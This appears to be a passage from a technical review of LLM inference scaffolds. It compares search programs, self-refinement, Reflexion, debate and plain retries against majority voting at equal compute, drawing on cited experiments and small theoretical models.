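A program that makes many calls can also enlarge V, the set of predictors. Xu and colleagues show that adding predictors to the set never increases the remaining uncertainty. The interesting case is a program that computes something no single call could.

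### What a search program can compute

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that such programs exist, given a standard conjecture. Their example is graph reachability. On a map of N towns joined by one-way roads, the problem is to decide whether any route leads from a start s to a destination t.

The scaffold asks the model only local questions: is there a road from this town straight to that one? Answering means looking up one entry in a table. The scaffold does the rest with breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm:

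1. Mark s as visited and put it on the frontier, the list of towns reached in the latest step.
2. For each town on the frontier, ask whether a road leads to each unvisited town.
3. Mark the towns found this way as visited, and make them the new frontier.
4. Repeat until the frontier is empty. The answer is yes if t has been visited.

Suppose the towns are s, a, b and t, with roads from s to a, from a to t, and from b to t. The program makes three queries about s and finds a. It makes two about a and finds t, then one about t, which finds no new town. After six queries it returns yes. For N towns, it needs at most N² queries and memory proportional to N. The program's code is the same for every map and contains no information about any particular map.

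Now give the whole map to one model and ask for the answer directly. The proof that this fails has three steps.

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, any problem it can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows polynomially with input length, including gates that take a majority vote.

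Letting the model write a short chain of thought doesn't take it beyond TC⁰. If the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of possible chains is polynomial in n. With a two-symbol alphabet and chains of about log₂ n symbols, for example, there are roughly n possible chains. A circuit can test all of them at the same time with two extra layers.

Reachability is as hard as any problem in NL, the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess which step to take next. Very simple circuits can rewrite any NL problem as a reachability problem, so if a model solved reachability on every map, all of NL would be inside TC⁰. Complexity theorists widely believe that it isn't.

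This result shows that a program that adds no information about the answer can help a model solve a problem it couldn't solve alone. But the result concerns all maps as they grow without bound, so it doesn't rule out a model that does well on the maps people care about. The program also gets up to N² calls, while the model alone gets one pass. A long chain of thought removes the barrier, because the model can then write out the search itself. Gai and colleagues cite a related theorem by Mirtaheri and colleagues, which suggests that the length of a single chain matters more than the number of chains. On a similar connectivity task, one long chain succeeds where a majority vote over many short ones fails, again assuming a standard conjecture.

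The theorem also assumes that every local answer is correct. A search over 100 towns can need up to 4,950 questions. At a 1% error rate, about 50 of those answers would be wrong, and reporting even one road that doesn't exist can change the final answer from "no" to "yes". Real language models make local errors, which is one reason practical search scaffolds tend to include a verifier.

### Can a model learn to do without the scaffold?

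If a scaffold supplies computation that a single pass lacks, training the same model on records of its runs shouldn't reproduce the scaffold's results. Gai and colleagues tested this by training a student without a scaffold to imitate the model with its scaffold.

The largest test used competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The scaffold, Branching, arranges calls in a tree. At the bottom, the model solves the problem independently many times. At each higher level, it reads several solutions and writes a new one, until a single solution remains. With four branches at each point and three levels of merging, this takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls. The model alone solved about 31% of the 500 test problems, and the 85-call tree, which served as the teacher, solved 43.6%. Student models of the same size levelled off near 36%. Training more of the student's parameters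 added only 2.2 points, while a student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher.

That fits the theory, but other explanations fit too. A 4-billion-parameter model should solve more competition problems than a 1.7-billion one whether or not it has learned anything from the tree, so its success is weak evidence that it learned the scaffold's method. Gai and colleagues didn't compare the tree with a majority vote over 85 independent answers, so we can't tell how much of the 12.6-point gain came from structure and how much from extra sampling.

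The experiments with tiny models are cleaner because the researchers trained them from scratch. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target, a search scaffold solved 99% of familiar puzzles and 98% of a harder set. Students of the same size, fine-tuned from the base model, scored close to it even with 20 times as many examples. Larger students did better. They outperformed their teacher when the scaffold was a backtracking method, but with the search scaffold they only narrowed the gap from 65 points to 13.

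Longer reasoning also closed the gap. On arithmetic expressions that take 20 steps to simplify, a model trained to write only a few of the steps did far worse than the same model with a scaffold, but models trained to write 19 or all 20 steps matched the scaffolded model's accuracy. So for a reasoning model that already writes thousands of tokens, a scaffold may add less computation than these tests suggest.

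Several of these scaffolds contained a verifier, and their gains can't count as evidence for structure alone.

| Scaffold | Task | What checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | Graph reachability (a proof, with no experiment) | Nothing; the theorem assumes correct local answers |
| Branching | Competition mathematics | Nothing while it runs |
| A* search | Sokoban | No separate verifier, but the program knows the rules and the box's distance from the target |
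| VGB (backtracking) | Nested brackets, Sokoban | A verifier that estimates the chance of still reaching a valid solution |
| Simple backtracking | Nested brackets | A verifier that flags a wrong symbol |
| Step-by-step search | Arithmetic | An oracle that compares each step with the true solution |

Only the top two rows are directly relevant to scaffolds without an external signal. Even Branching used the answer key during training, because the researchers kept only the runs that ended in a correct answer. Its teacher did not have the answer key at test time, so the 43.6% is still valid.

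Branching helped a stronger model less. Gai and colleagues tried it on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to write olympiad proofs. Trees of five to seven calls gave no clear gain over a single attempt. A tree of 40 calls did give a clear gain, but its full record was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times what the model could take in for training.

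### Templates that contain knowledge of the task

The zero at the start of this section holds only if the template's author has learned nothing about the answer to the problem. An author who never looked at that answer can still have learned something about it from the answers to other problems.

A prompt that is the same for every problem can give the model new information if the answers all follow a rule the model doesn't know. Suppose a set of questions contains dates such as 03/04, and the expected answers always put the day first. Given one question alone, a model may assign equal probability to 3 April and 4 March. Someone who has seen a few solved examples can add "the day comes first" to the template. This removes one bit of uncertainty on every question, so I(Y;T|X) is one bit, even though the template's author never saw the answer to the question being asked. The template still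 can't show whether the model has made a mistake on a particular question.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, an AI builder wrote a scaffold for a target model that had to answer 3,900 questions about what characters in short scenarios believe and want. The builder could test and revise its scaffold using 195 sample questions with their answers. As the target, GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% with a simple prompt. It averaged 76.3% across 57 AI-written scaffolds and scored 91.2% with the best one. With a scaffold that people had designed for such questions, it scored 93.9%.

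Much of this gain came from code that answered questions in place of the model. In runs with a record of how each answer was produced, accuracy rose with the share of questions that code or fixed rules handled (a correlation of 0.72). That correlation partly reflects who built the scaffold, since the strongest builders also wrote the most effective code. One scaffold by Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 46% of questions this way and scored 87.0%, while one by GPT-5.4-mini handled 75% and scored 74.9%.

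GPT-5.4-mini also built scaffolds for itself, and these raised its accuracy by 21.7 points in one coding environment and 16.8 in another. Scaffolds from other builders raised it by 26.6 and 31.4 points in the same environments. A stronger builder therefore helps, but the model achieved more than half of the gain in each environment without one.

GPT-5.4-mini had an external signal when it built its own scaffolds, because it was also given the 195 labelled questions. Its first scaffolds averaged 55.2% on those questions and its best ones 71.1%, so most of the improvement came while it could compare its results with the right answers. Its scaffolds raised accuracy from 50.3% to 98.1% on BigToM, where the wording of a question often reveals what a character has seen, but only from 46.9% to 47.4% on MuMA-ToM, which is much harder to reduce to rules.

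Jeong, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *When Thoughts Meet Facts*, put the knowledge into text instead of code. They gave a model 50 solved training questions that each required facts from several documents, and had it write short reusable templates. One, "Headquarters to Landmark", lists three steps: identify the company from its description, find its headquarters city, and recall famous buildings there. The system then tried the templates on more training questions, compared the results with the correct answers, and rewrote or discarded those that did badly.

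With these templates, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 64.0 across four tests. The best alternative, which supplied the same documents and asked for step-by-step reasoning, averaged 56.3. Templates written by Gemini or GPT helped Claude almost as much as the ones it wrote itself, so the templates seem to contain knowledge about the task more than advice suited to one model.

On CRAG, a test with many questions about obscure topics, templates helped Claude most when they came from similar questions. Claude scored 17.3 with the documents alone, 30.1 with templates from CRAG's own training questions, 21.7 with templates from a related test, and 18.3 with templates from a set of questions on housing law. With a plain request to think step by step, it scored 18.9. The housing templates had the same form as the others, so this suggests that the form added about one point and knowledge of the right kind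 of question added nearly 12. On another of the tests, the score was 78.5 with templates that Jeong and colleagues built from the test questions themselves, compared with 73.3 with the ordinary templates. If they built them the usual way, with the correct answers included, the 78.5 reflects leaked answers more than a fair upper limit.

*Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring structure and borrowed knowledge side by side. In its Self-Thought method, the model answers a question, describes the task in a set format (the key values, the restrictions, a more general version of the problem, and a version as a Python exercise), and then answers again. In Distil-Thought, a smaller model also receives a description that GPT-4o-mini wrote for another question. The researchers picked this description at random from cases where GPT-4o-mini had successfully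 corrected itself, so the answer key played a small part in the choice.

These are the averages over five tests of arithmetic puzzles, word sorting, chess and competition mathematics, in percent.

| Model | First answer | With its own task description | With GPT-4o-mini's description as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 | 44 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 22 | 28 |

The models' own descriptions contained no outside information, yet they raised accuracy by 16 and 11 points. Part of this gain may come from making up for a weak first prompt, as in Huang and colleagues' word-list experiment. For competition problems, the first prompt gave the question and asked for an answer without asking for working. Borrowed descriptions added more on average but weren't always better. On word sorting, Qwen scored 66.3% with its own description and 48.8% when it also had GPT-4o-mini's.

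Rahmani and colleagues also report how many answers each method repaired and spoiled, which allows a rough comparison between the borrowed description and a perfect verdict on which first answers were right. Llama's first answers averaged 27.8%. Self-Refine repaired wrong answers on 10.2% of questions, so it would have reached about 38% if a perfect verdict had kept it from changing any right ones. With the borrowed description and no verdict, Llama reached 61.7%, and adding a perfect verdict would have raised that only to about 64.7%. On these tasks, one well-chosen description of the job improved accuracy far more than knowing which first answers were right would have.

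This is because Llama had few right answers to lose. In the chess test, which asked for a move that gives checkmate, it got 8.0% right at first and 38.7% after revising with the borrowed description, but every answer in the original 8.0% had become wrong. A model that starts at 95% would lose most of its score to revisions like that, and it can't tell from a fixed description which answers to leave alone.

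## Do scaffolds beat repeated sampling at the same cost?

Most of the gains described so far, such as the 12.6 points from the 85-call tree that Gai and colleagues tested, are measured against a single answer from the same model. Comparisons like this are still common. *GVS5H* (2026) describes a coding scaffold with a plan, a brainstorm, up to ten rounds of work and a final pass. The scaffold beat a single call for every model tested, but it used about three times as many output tokens.

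Generating more text can raise accuracy even without a scaffold. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 150 GSM8K questions. The model got 70.1% right with one randomly sampled chain of thought and 80.9% with a majority vote over 16. A scaffold that generates as much text as 16 chains therefore has to beat 80.9% to show that its structure helps.

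### How to build an equal-cost comparison

Mirzaei's procedure has four steps:

1. Generate a pool of 16 independent chains for each question, and record each chain's answer and length.
2. To find out how well N chains would do, draw N at random from the pool, take the most frequent answer and add up their tokens. Repeat this 200 times and average the results.
3. Do this for several values of N from 1 to 16, which gives a curve of accuracy against tokens.
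4. Run the scaffold on the same questions, count every token it generates, including criticisms and verdicts, and compare its accuracy with the curve at that cost.

Self-Refine, for example, made seven calls per question and used 1,784 tokens on average, about as many as six ordinary chains. It got 72.0% of questions right, 6.3 points below the repeated-sampling curve, which is at 78.3% for the same number of tokens.

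Two details of the procedure slightly favour the scaffolds. When a scaffold's token count falls between two points on the curve, Mirzaei draws a straight line between them. This slightly underestimates the accuracy of repeated sampling, because accuracy rises quickly at first and then flattens. The count also leaves out the tokens a model reads, and in Best-of-8 the model has to reread all eight of its solutions to pick one. Including input tokens increased that method's largest deficit from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

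### The first audit and a rival claim

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) was the first audit of this kind. It tested seven strategies, mainly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. That was enough for 20 votes, a three-round debate among six copies of the model, or ten Reflexion attempts with reflections in between. Voting regularly beat debate and Reflexion on three sets of mathematics problems and on CommonsenseQA, and Reflexion did worst of the three. On HotpotQA, voting only matched the other two, but voting with a plan-first prompt beat ordinary voting.

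Reflexion's weakness was its evaluator. It beat voting by a wide margin when an oracle judged its answers, but did worse than voting when GPT-4 judged them. On GSM8K, GPT-4 accepted 99.2% of correct answers but rejected only 15.6% of wrong ones, so a loop that relied on its judgments would have left most errors uncorrected.

One scaffold, Tree of Thoughts, did beat voting by a large margin on the Game of 24 with GPT-4, though it did much worse than voting with GPT-3.5. In this scaffold, the model proposes partial solutions, rates them, and drops the weak ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced the ratings with random choices, accuracy dropped steeply. Kamoi and colleagues had singled out the Game of 24 as one of the tasks that are easy to check, so one would expect a model's own ratings to be useful there.

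The audit used 100 questions per dataset and gave no confidence intervals, so differences of a few points could be noise.

Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024) had made the opposite claim a few months earlier in *Self-Discover*. Their scaffold gives a model some unlabelled examples of a task and a list of general techniques, such as breaking a problem into parts. The model selects techniques, adapts them to the task and turns them into a form to fill in. Creating the form takes three calls per task, and answering each question then takes one. GPT-4's average on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, rose from 75% with chain-of-thought prompting to 81%. Zhou and colleagues also report that Self-Discover beat self-consistency by more than 20% while using 10 to 40 times less computation than methods that rely on repeated calls.

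They counted calls, though, and acknowledge that their prompts and answers are longer than ordinary ones. The extra length probably doesn't overturn the result, since one answer would have to be about ten times as long to cost as much as the ten samples in the vote. The bigger problem is that they compared against voting on only two of the 23 tasks. The comparison shows that a well-chosen template can beat voting on some tasks, but gives little idea of how often.

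### Seven methods at their own cost

Mirzaei repeated the audit with confidence intervals. The seven methods were:

- greedy chain of thought, which always takes the most probable next token;
- a plan-first prompt;
- Self-Refine;
- Reflexion, which retries only if the model calls its own answer wrong;
- a forced version of Reflexion that always retries three times;
- Best-of-8;
- a two-round debate among three copies of the model.

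No method had access to the correct answers. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The 7B model was tested with only four of the methods, which makes 36 comparisons in all.

The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of voting at the same cost, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after Mirzaei corrected for testing several methods on the same model and dataset.

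| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-first prompt | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7\* | −5.1 | −3.6\* | −6.3\* |
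| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | −9.0\* | −5.3\* | −4.2 | −5.5\* | −10.1\* |
| Best-of-8 | −7.7\* | −8.1\* | −4.9 | −14.1\* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

None of the methods was reliably better than voting, and ten of the 36 comparisons were reliably worse. All ten are in the bottom three rows, where the model criticises, rewrites or judges its own work, and all 18 differences in those rows are negative. Only two of the ten remain reliable under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons: Best-of-8 with the 3B model on MATH-500, and forced Reflexion with the 7B model on MATH-500. The evidence from any single comparison is therefore modest, and the consistent direction of the differences in those rows is more persuasive.

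The plan-first prompt uses about as much compute as a single chain and performs about as well as voting with the same compute. Its one sizeable gain, 4.9 points, is in the setting where greedy chain of thought gained 5.7, so it probably comes from greedy decoding rather than planning. In each of the four settings, the plan-first prompt got one to five fewer questions right than greedy chain of thought, so planning didn't help, though it did no clear harm.

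Self-Refine generated roughly five to six times as much text as greedy chain of thought, but in five of the six settings it got exactly the same number of questions right. Either it corrected as many answers as it made wrong, or its revisions hardly ever changed an answer. Five exact ties in six settings is odd enough to check against the stored generations, which Mirzaei has released.

### Judging eight answers or counting them

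Best-of-8 allows a cleaner test, because a program can take the same eight solutions that the model judged and count the answers instead. The samples are identical, so any difference comes from the final choice. Counting did better in all six settings:

| Model and test | Model picks (%) | Most frequent answer (%) | Advantage of counting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 | 8.0 |
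| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 | 5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 | 2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 1.3 |

The four gaps below 7B are significant, but the two at 7B are not. The disagreements suggest that the gap closed mainly because the 7B model chose the majority answer more often, rather than because it judged better. On MATH-500, the model's pick differed from the majority answer on 55 of 150 questions at 1.5B, 48 at 3B and 24 at 7B. When exactly one of the two answers was right, it was the model's pick 9.5%, 3.6% and 33.3% of the time. The model would need to be right in more than half of these cases to beat majority voting. The 7B result rests on few questions, however, and a much larger model might behave differently.

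Some of the bad judging came from favoring the first solution, which the 1.5B model picked about three-quarters of the time. A more careful judging prompt might have done better, and Mirzaei cites work in which a model with about 7B parameters, trained to verify its own answers, beat voting.

### The loop that never ran

With the smallest model (1.5B), Reflexion scores 3.9 and 1.7 points above the curve without ever reflecting or retrying, because the model labelled its first answer correct on all 300 questions. Those scores come from a single chain of thought followed by a short verdict. The 3B model accepted its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions, so Reflexion reflected and retried much more often, and its score fell slightly below the curve.

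Final accuracy doesn't show whether the loop is inactive, so a study of any self-triggered method needs to report how often it triggers. In Shinn and colleagues' original coding experiments, the timing of retries depended partly on test results. Without such a check, the loop relies on the model's own judgement of when to retry, which the small model lacked.

Reflexion never retried on the 1.5B model, so it should have matched greedy chain of thought exactly, but it scored 74.0% against 72.0% on GSM8K and 46.0% against 47.3% on MATH-500. Mirzaei treats such runs as perfectly repeatable, but they seem to vary by a point or two, and the confidence intervals don't include that variation.

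### How much depends on the token limit

Mirzaei capped each call at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long MATH-500 solutions before they reached an answer. Voting can still produce an answer when some chains are cut off, but a method that relies on one chain scores zero on the question if that chain is cut off. Mirzaei therefore repeated the comparison using only the questions that every method and every sample had answered.

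With the 7B model, that left 109 of the 150 questions, and Best-of-8 went from 2.4 points below voting to 2.7 points above it, a significant difference. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. With the 3B model, the plan-first prompt's advantage grew from 4.9 to 8.5 points and became significant. These subsets leave out the longest and hardest problems, so they aren't a fairer test. But the finding that nothing beats voting on MATH-500 depends partly on the token limit. On GSM8K, every response contained a readable answer, so this problem doesn't affect the negative results there.

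### Debate and the vote at the end of it

In Mirzaei's tests, debate lost the least on average among the methods that always make several calls, and it is the only one of them that ends in a vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of debate's benefit comes from that vote. They had five copies of a model answer each question, then either took the majority answer at once or let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own for up to five rounds before voting.

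Averaged over seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with an immediate vote. Llama 3.1-8B scored 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4% respectively. The vote also took less compute, because it used only the first round of answers. Its lead with Qwen came largely from one arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting still led by about two points without the arithmetic test. So on most of these tasks debate did no better than voting, though it usually wasn't much worse.

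Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how an agent changes its mind. Suppose its belief consists of A pieces of evidence, of which a share p favours the right answer. It reads n answers from other agents and counts each as one more piece of evidence. If the others are on average as likely to be right as it is, about n·p of those answers are right, and its expected new belief is

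(A·p + n·p) / (A + n) = p.

An agent with three pieces of evidence for the right answer and two against has p = 0.6. If it reads five answers, on average three will be right, so its expected belief is 6/10, still 0.6. This makes its belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Individual debates may move towards the truth or away from it, but the average doesn't change.

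Voting can raise accuracy above that of the average agent. If five independent agents each have a 60% chance of being right on a two-option question, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Debate can weaken this effect by making the agents agree before they vote. Wang and colleagues found that answers became less varied with every round of debate.

The proof assumes that agents count each other's answers without weighing the arguments behind them. Agents that could recognise the better argument would improve on average. Real models' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, which is evidence that they behave like the agents in the proof.

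Choi and colleagues then tried using an oracle to stop agents from abandoning right answers. For Qwen, this raised the average score of a five-round debate from 70.8% to 82.9%, above the 76.9% from voting alone. When they replaced the oracle with the majority, so that an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's most common one, the score was 75.2%. This signal, computed from the model's own answers, produced some of the oracle's gain, but the debate still did worse than voting alone.

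### Evidence in favour of building on earlier attempts

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports a result that conflicts with all the evidence above. It tested five open models on separate chains and on sequences in which each attempt builds on the previous ones. Both methods had the same maximum number of tokens and chose the final answer by vote. The sequences scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six attempts in sequence and 30.0% with six separate chains.

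The token limit may explain much of that gap. Each attempt had at most 4,096 tokens, and a solution to an AIME problem can be longer. A separate attempt that reaches the limit before finishing gives no answer, but the next attempt in a sequence can continue the unfinished work. On GPQA the differences were usually much smaller, between −0.5 and 4.1 points in 11 of 15 comparisons. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds instead that separate attempts do better across several families of reasoning models in mathematics and coding. Its main explanation is that sequential attempts explore fewer different solutions.

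Reasoning models can also use the budget to run one chain for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent the same total number of thinking tokens that each of five multi-agent designs divided among its agents. On questions that require several facts, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. They didn't compare the single agent with majority voting.

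### Newer models and answers that nobody can count

The closest test on current models is *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which counted the cost of every call to five inexpensive reasoning models. For each mathematics problem, a model generated three answers and then chose one. The chosen answer was correct in 186 of 292 cases, compared with 182 for a vote over the same answers. The difference could easily be chance, and voting cost 12–21% less. This resembles Mirzaei's result at 7B, where choosing no longer did worse than voting but didn't clearly beat it.

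One round of Self-Refine raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 46 to 48 correct out of 60, at about 9.6 cents per problem. Sampling three answers and voting got 50 correct at 14.4 cents. Qwen3-Next fell from 31 to 30 after revising. Sixty problems are too few to show whether revision or sampling works better. Self-review was more clearly harmful on office-style workflows, in which the model operates apps. Flash completed 55 of 160 tasks when it reviewed its progress after every two steps, down from 78, and the cost rose by half.

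The strongest model in that study, Claude Opus 5.5, answered each question only once, as a reference, so there are still few tests of whether the best models of late 2026 gain more from scaffolds than from voting at the same cost.

Voting now works for some answers longer than a number. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026), for example, runs up to 64 candidate programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. For essays, Mirzaei points out that the alternative to self-criticism may be picking a draft arbitrarily, which self-criticism might well beat. Self-Refine's largest gains were on tasks other than mathematics, so testing it only on mathematics may be unfair.

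There is little evidence on such tasks. When Choi and colleagues used debate to summarise news articles, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary hardly changed over three rounds. *O-Researcher* (2026) reports a larger effect on long research reports, where dividing the work among parallel processes raised GPT-5's overall score from 42.9 to 49.6. The baseline was GPT-5 without the parallel processes, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. A fair control would use the same number of tokens to write several complete reports and then choose one, which requires a judge.

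## Do scaffolds beat simply telling the model to try again?

A retry loop also needs a way to judge answers, and papers use "retry" whether or not that judgment comes from outside the model.

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on each independent try. A program checks every answer, stops at the first correct one and allows up to k tries. The loop fails only if all k tries fail, so its accuracy is

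1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of being right, a loop that stops when a checker confirms a correct answer has a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance of succeeding within five attempts. Without the checker, the program sends "try again" four times, whatever the model answers, and returns the fifth answer, which is right 40% of the time. The retry prompt is the same in both loops, so the 52-point difference comes entirely from the stopping signal.

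The formula assumes that every question is equally hard. If the model always solves the same 40% of questions and never solves the rest, its score after five checked tries is still 40%. Real tests fall between these two cases.

Results in *DENSE* (2026) allow a comparison of both stopping rules on the same runs. An agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.7 attempted 89 tasks three times each and succeeded in 119 of the 267 runs. After reflecting on each run, it did the task again from scratch. It repaired 20 failures but lost 36 earlier successes, so its total fell to 103. Had a checker stopped it after each success, the total would have been 119 + 20 = 139. (Reflection may not have caused all 36 losses, because an agent that starts again can also fail by chance.)

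### Taking the critique out of the loop

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested which parts of a self-critique loop mattered. They had GPT-4 attempt 100 problems from each of four domains: the Game of 24; graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours; Blocksworld, where the model must plan how to rearrange stacked blocks; and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same planning problems with odd names, such as "succumb" for an action.

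The full loop worked much like Self-Refine. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged and criticised it in a separate call. If it rejected the solution, it tried again with all its earlier answers and criticisms in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds.

The researchers then replaced GPT-4's judgement with a sound verifier, a program whose verdicts are always correct. In one version, the verifier reported only that the answer was wrong. In another, it identified the first error. Finally, they removed the criticism, the failure notice and the history, and simply resent the original prompt until the verifier accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

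| Domain | One answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Verifier reports "wrong" | Verifier names first error | Same prompt, 15 tries | Same prompt, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique lowered the score in three of the four domains. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so a loop that relied on GPT-4's verdicts would discard most of its correct answers.

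Re-asking the same prompt kept most of the verifier's benefit. In every domain except Blocksworld, 25 tries with the same prompt beat every version with feedback, and they kept token use low because the prompt never grew. But the verifier was essential. Without it, a majority vote over 15 answers scored within two points of a single answer in all four domains.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism matters much less than earlier work claimed. Their Blocksworld results don't fit that conclusion well, because naming the first error raised the score by 47 points over a single answer, while 15 tries without criticism raised it by 28.

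Plain retries also gained much less than the formula predicts if all problems are equally hard. On the Game of 24, a 5% chance per try should give 54% after 15 tries, but GPT-4 reached 28%. On Blocksworld, the formula predicts almost 100%, but the actual result was 68%. Some problems were evidently close to impossible for GPT-4 with the plain prompt, and a scaffold can help most on these.

The same paper compares plain retries with Tree of Thoughts, the search scaffold that had beaten voting on the Game of 24. In its original paper, Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of the same 100 puzzles, at roughly the cost of 150 chain-of-thought prompts per puzzle. GPT-4 solved 70% with 150 plain tries and a sound verifier. Tree of Thoughts did well to roughly match retries that had a perfect verifier, because it relied on GPT-4's own ratings to guide its search.

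### Retries on a fixed budget

In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) argued for plain retries on the basis of dollar cost. They compared a direct prompt, chain-of-thought prompting, Tree of Thoughts and Reflexion, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Each method attempted every problem once, then retried the unsolved ones until it had solved them all or spent its budget. The tests were 100 Game of 24 puzzles, 161 HumanEval programs and 100 HotpotQA questions.

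Within these budgets, the simple prompts usually did better than the elaborate scaffolds. GPT-4o-mini solved 94% of the Game of 24 puzzles with chain-of-thought prompting. With more random sampling, it solved all of them on half the budget. Potamitis and Arora contrast this with a refinement system that costs about $600 to run on the same 100 puzzles using GPT-4. But GPT-4 is a much more expensive model, so the saving doesn't come from simpler prompting alone.

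The method is called "retrials without feedback" because the model receives no explanation of its failure, but the program that runs the loop does receive feedback. It checks the arithmetic on the Game of 24 and runs tests on HumanEval. On HotpotQA, it acts as an oracle, comparing each answer with the hidden correct one, as in the original Reflexion experiments.

All four methods had these verdicts, so the comparison is reasonable. It suggests that when a program can check whether an answer is right, a small budget is better spent on more attempts than on more elaborate ones. It doesn't suggest that retries would work without the verdicts. Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion and Tree of Thoughts to overtake the simple prompts on HumanEval if the budget is larger.

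### Reflection after a known failure

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, reported the opposite, that reflecting on a failure beat a bare retry. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then retried the ones they had missed. In the bare retry, the model was told only that its first answer was wrong. In the other versions, it was also given something it had written about its mistake. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.7% with a bare retry, 84.0% with general advice, 87.6% with an explanation of the error, and 92.5% with a worked solution.

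The models could see the correct answer when they wrote these reflections. Renze and Guven then redacted the answer's letter and wording, but they acknowledge that it can still leak indirectly, since a worked solution can reveal the answer even without its last line. General advice is probably the least revealing of the three, and it beat a bare retry by only 1.3 points.

The bare retry was also a weak baseline. GPT-4 corrected 41 of its 214 errors, or 19%. Guessing at random among the remaining options would correct about 33% of errors on four-option questions and 25% on five-option questions. The prompt template for the second attempt did not include the rejected answer, so GPT-4 may often have chosen it again.

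Several experiments from 2026 do not show the model the correct answers. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested small coding models on 378 Python tasks, allowing up to eight retries and stopping once a program passed the tests. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, resending the original prompt brought the success rate to 74.9%. Three other versions also showed the model its failed program, along with a failure notice, the test output, or the test output and a request to diagnose the problem. All three reached 68.8%. At 7 billion parameters, the version with a diagnosis used 2.5 times as many tokens as plain retries and scored 82.8% against their 82.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

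The likely cause is anchoring. When the models saw their failed program, they wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started over. The version with test output still beat the 1.5-billion-parameter model's first answers by 12.2 points, so the harm is visible only against plain retries.

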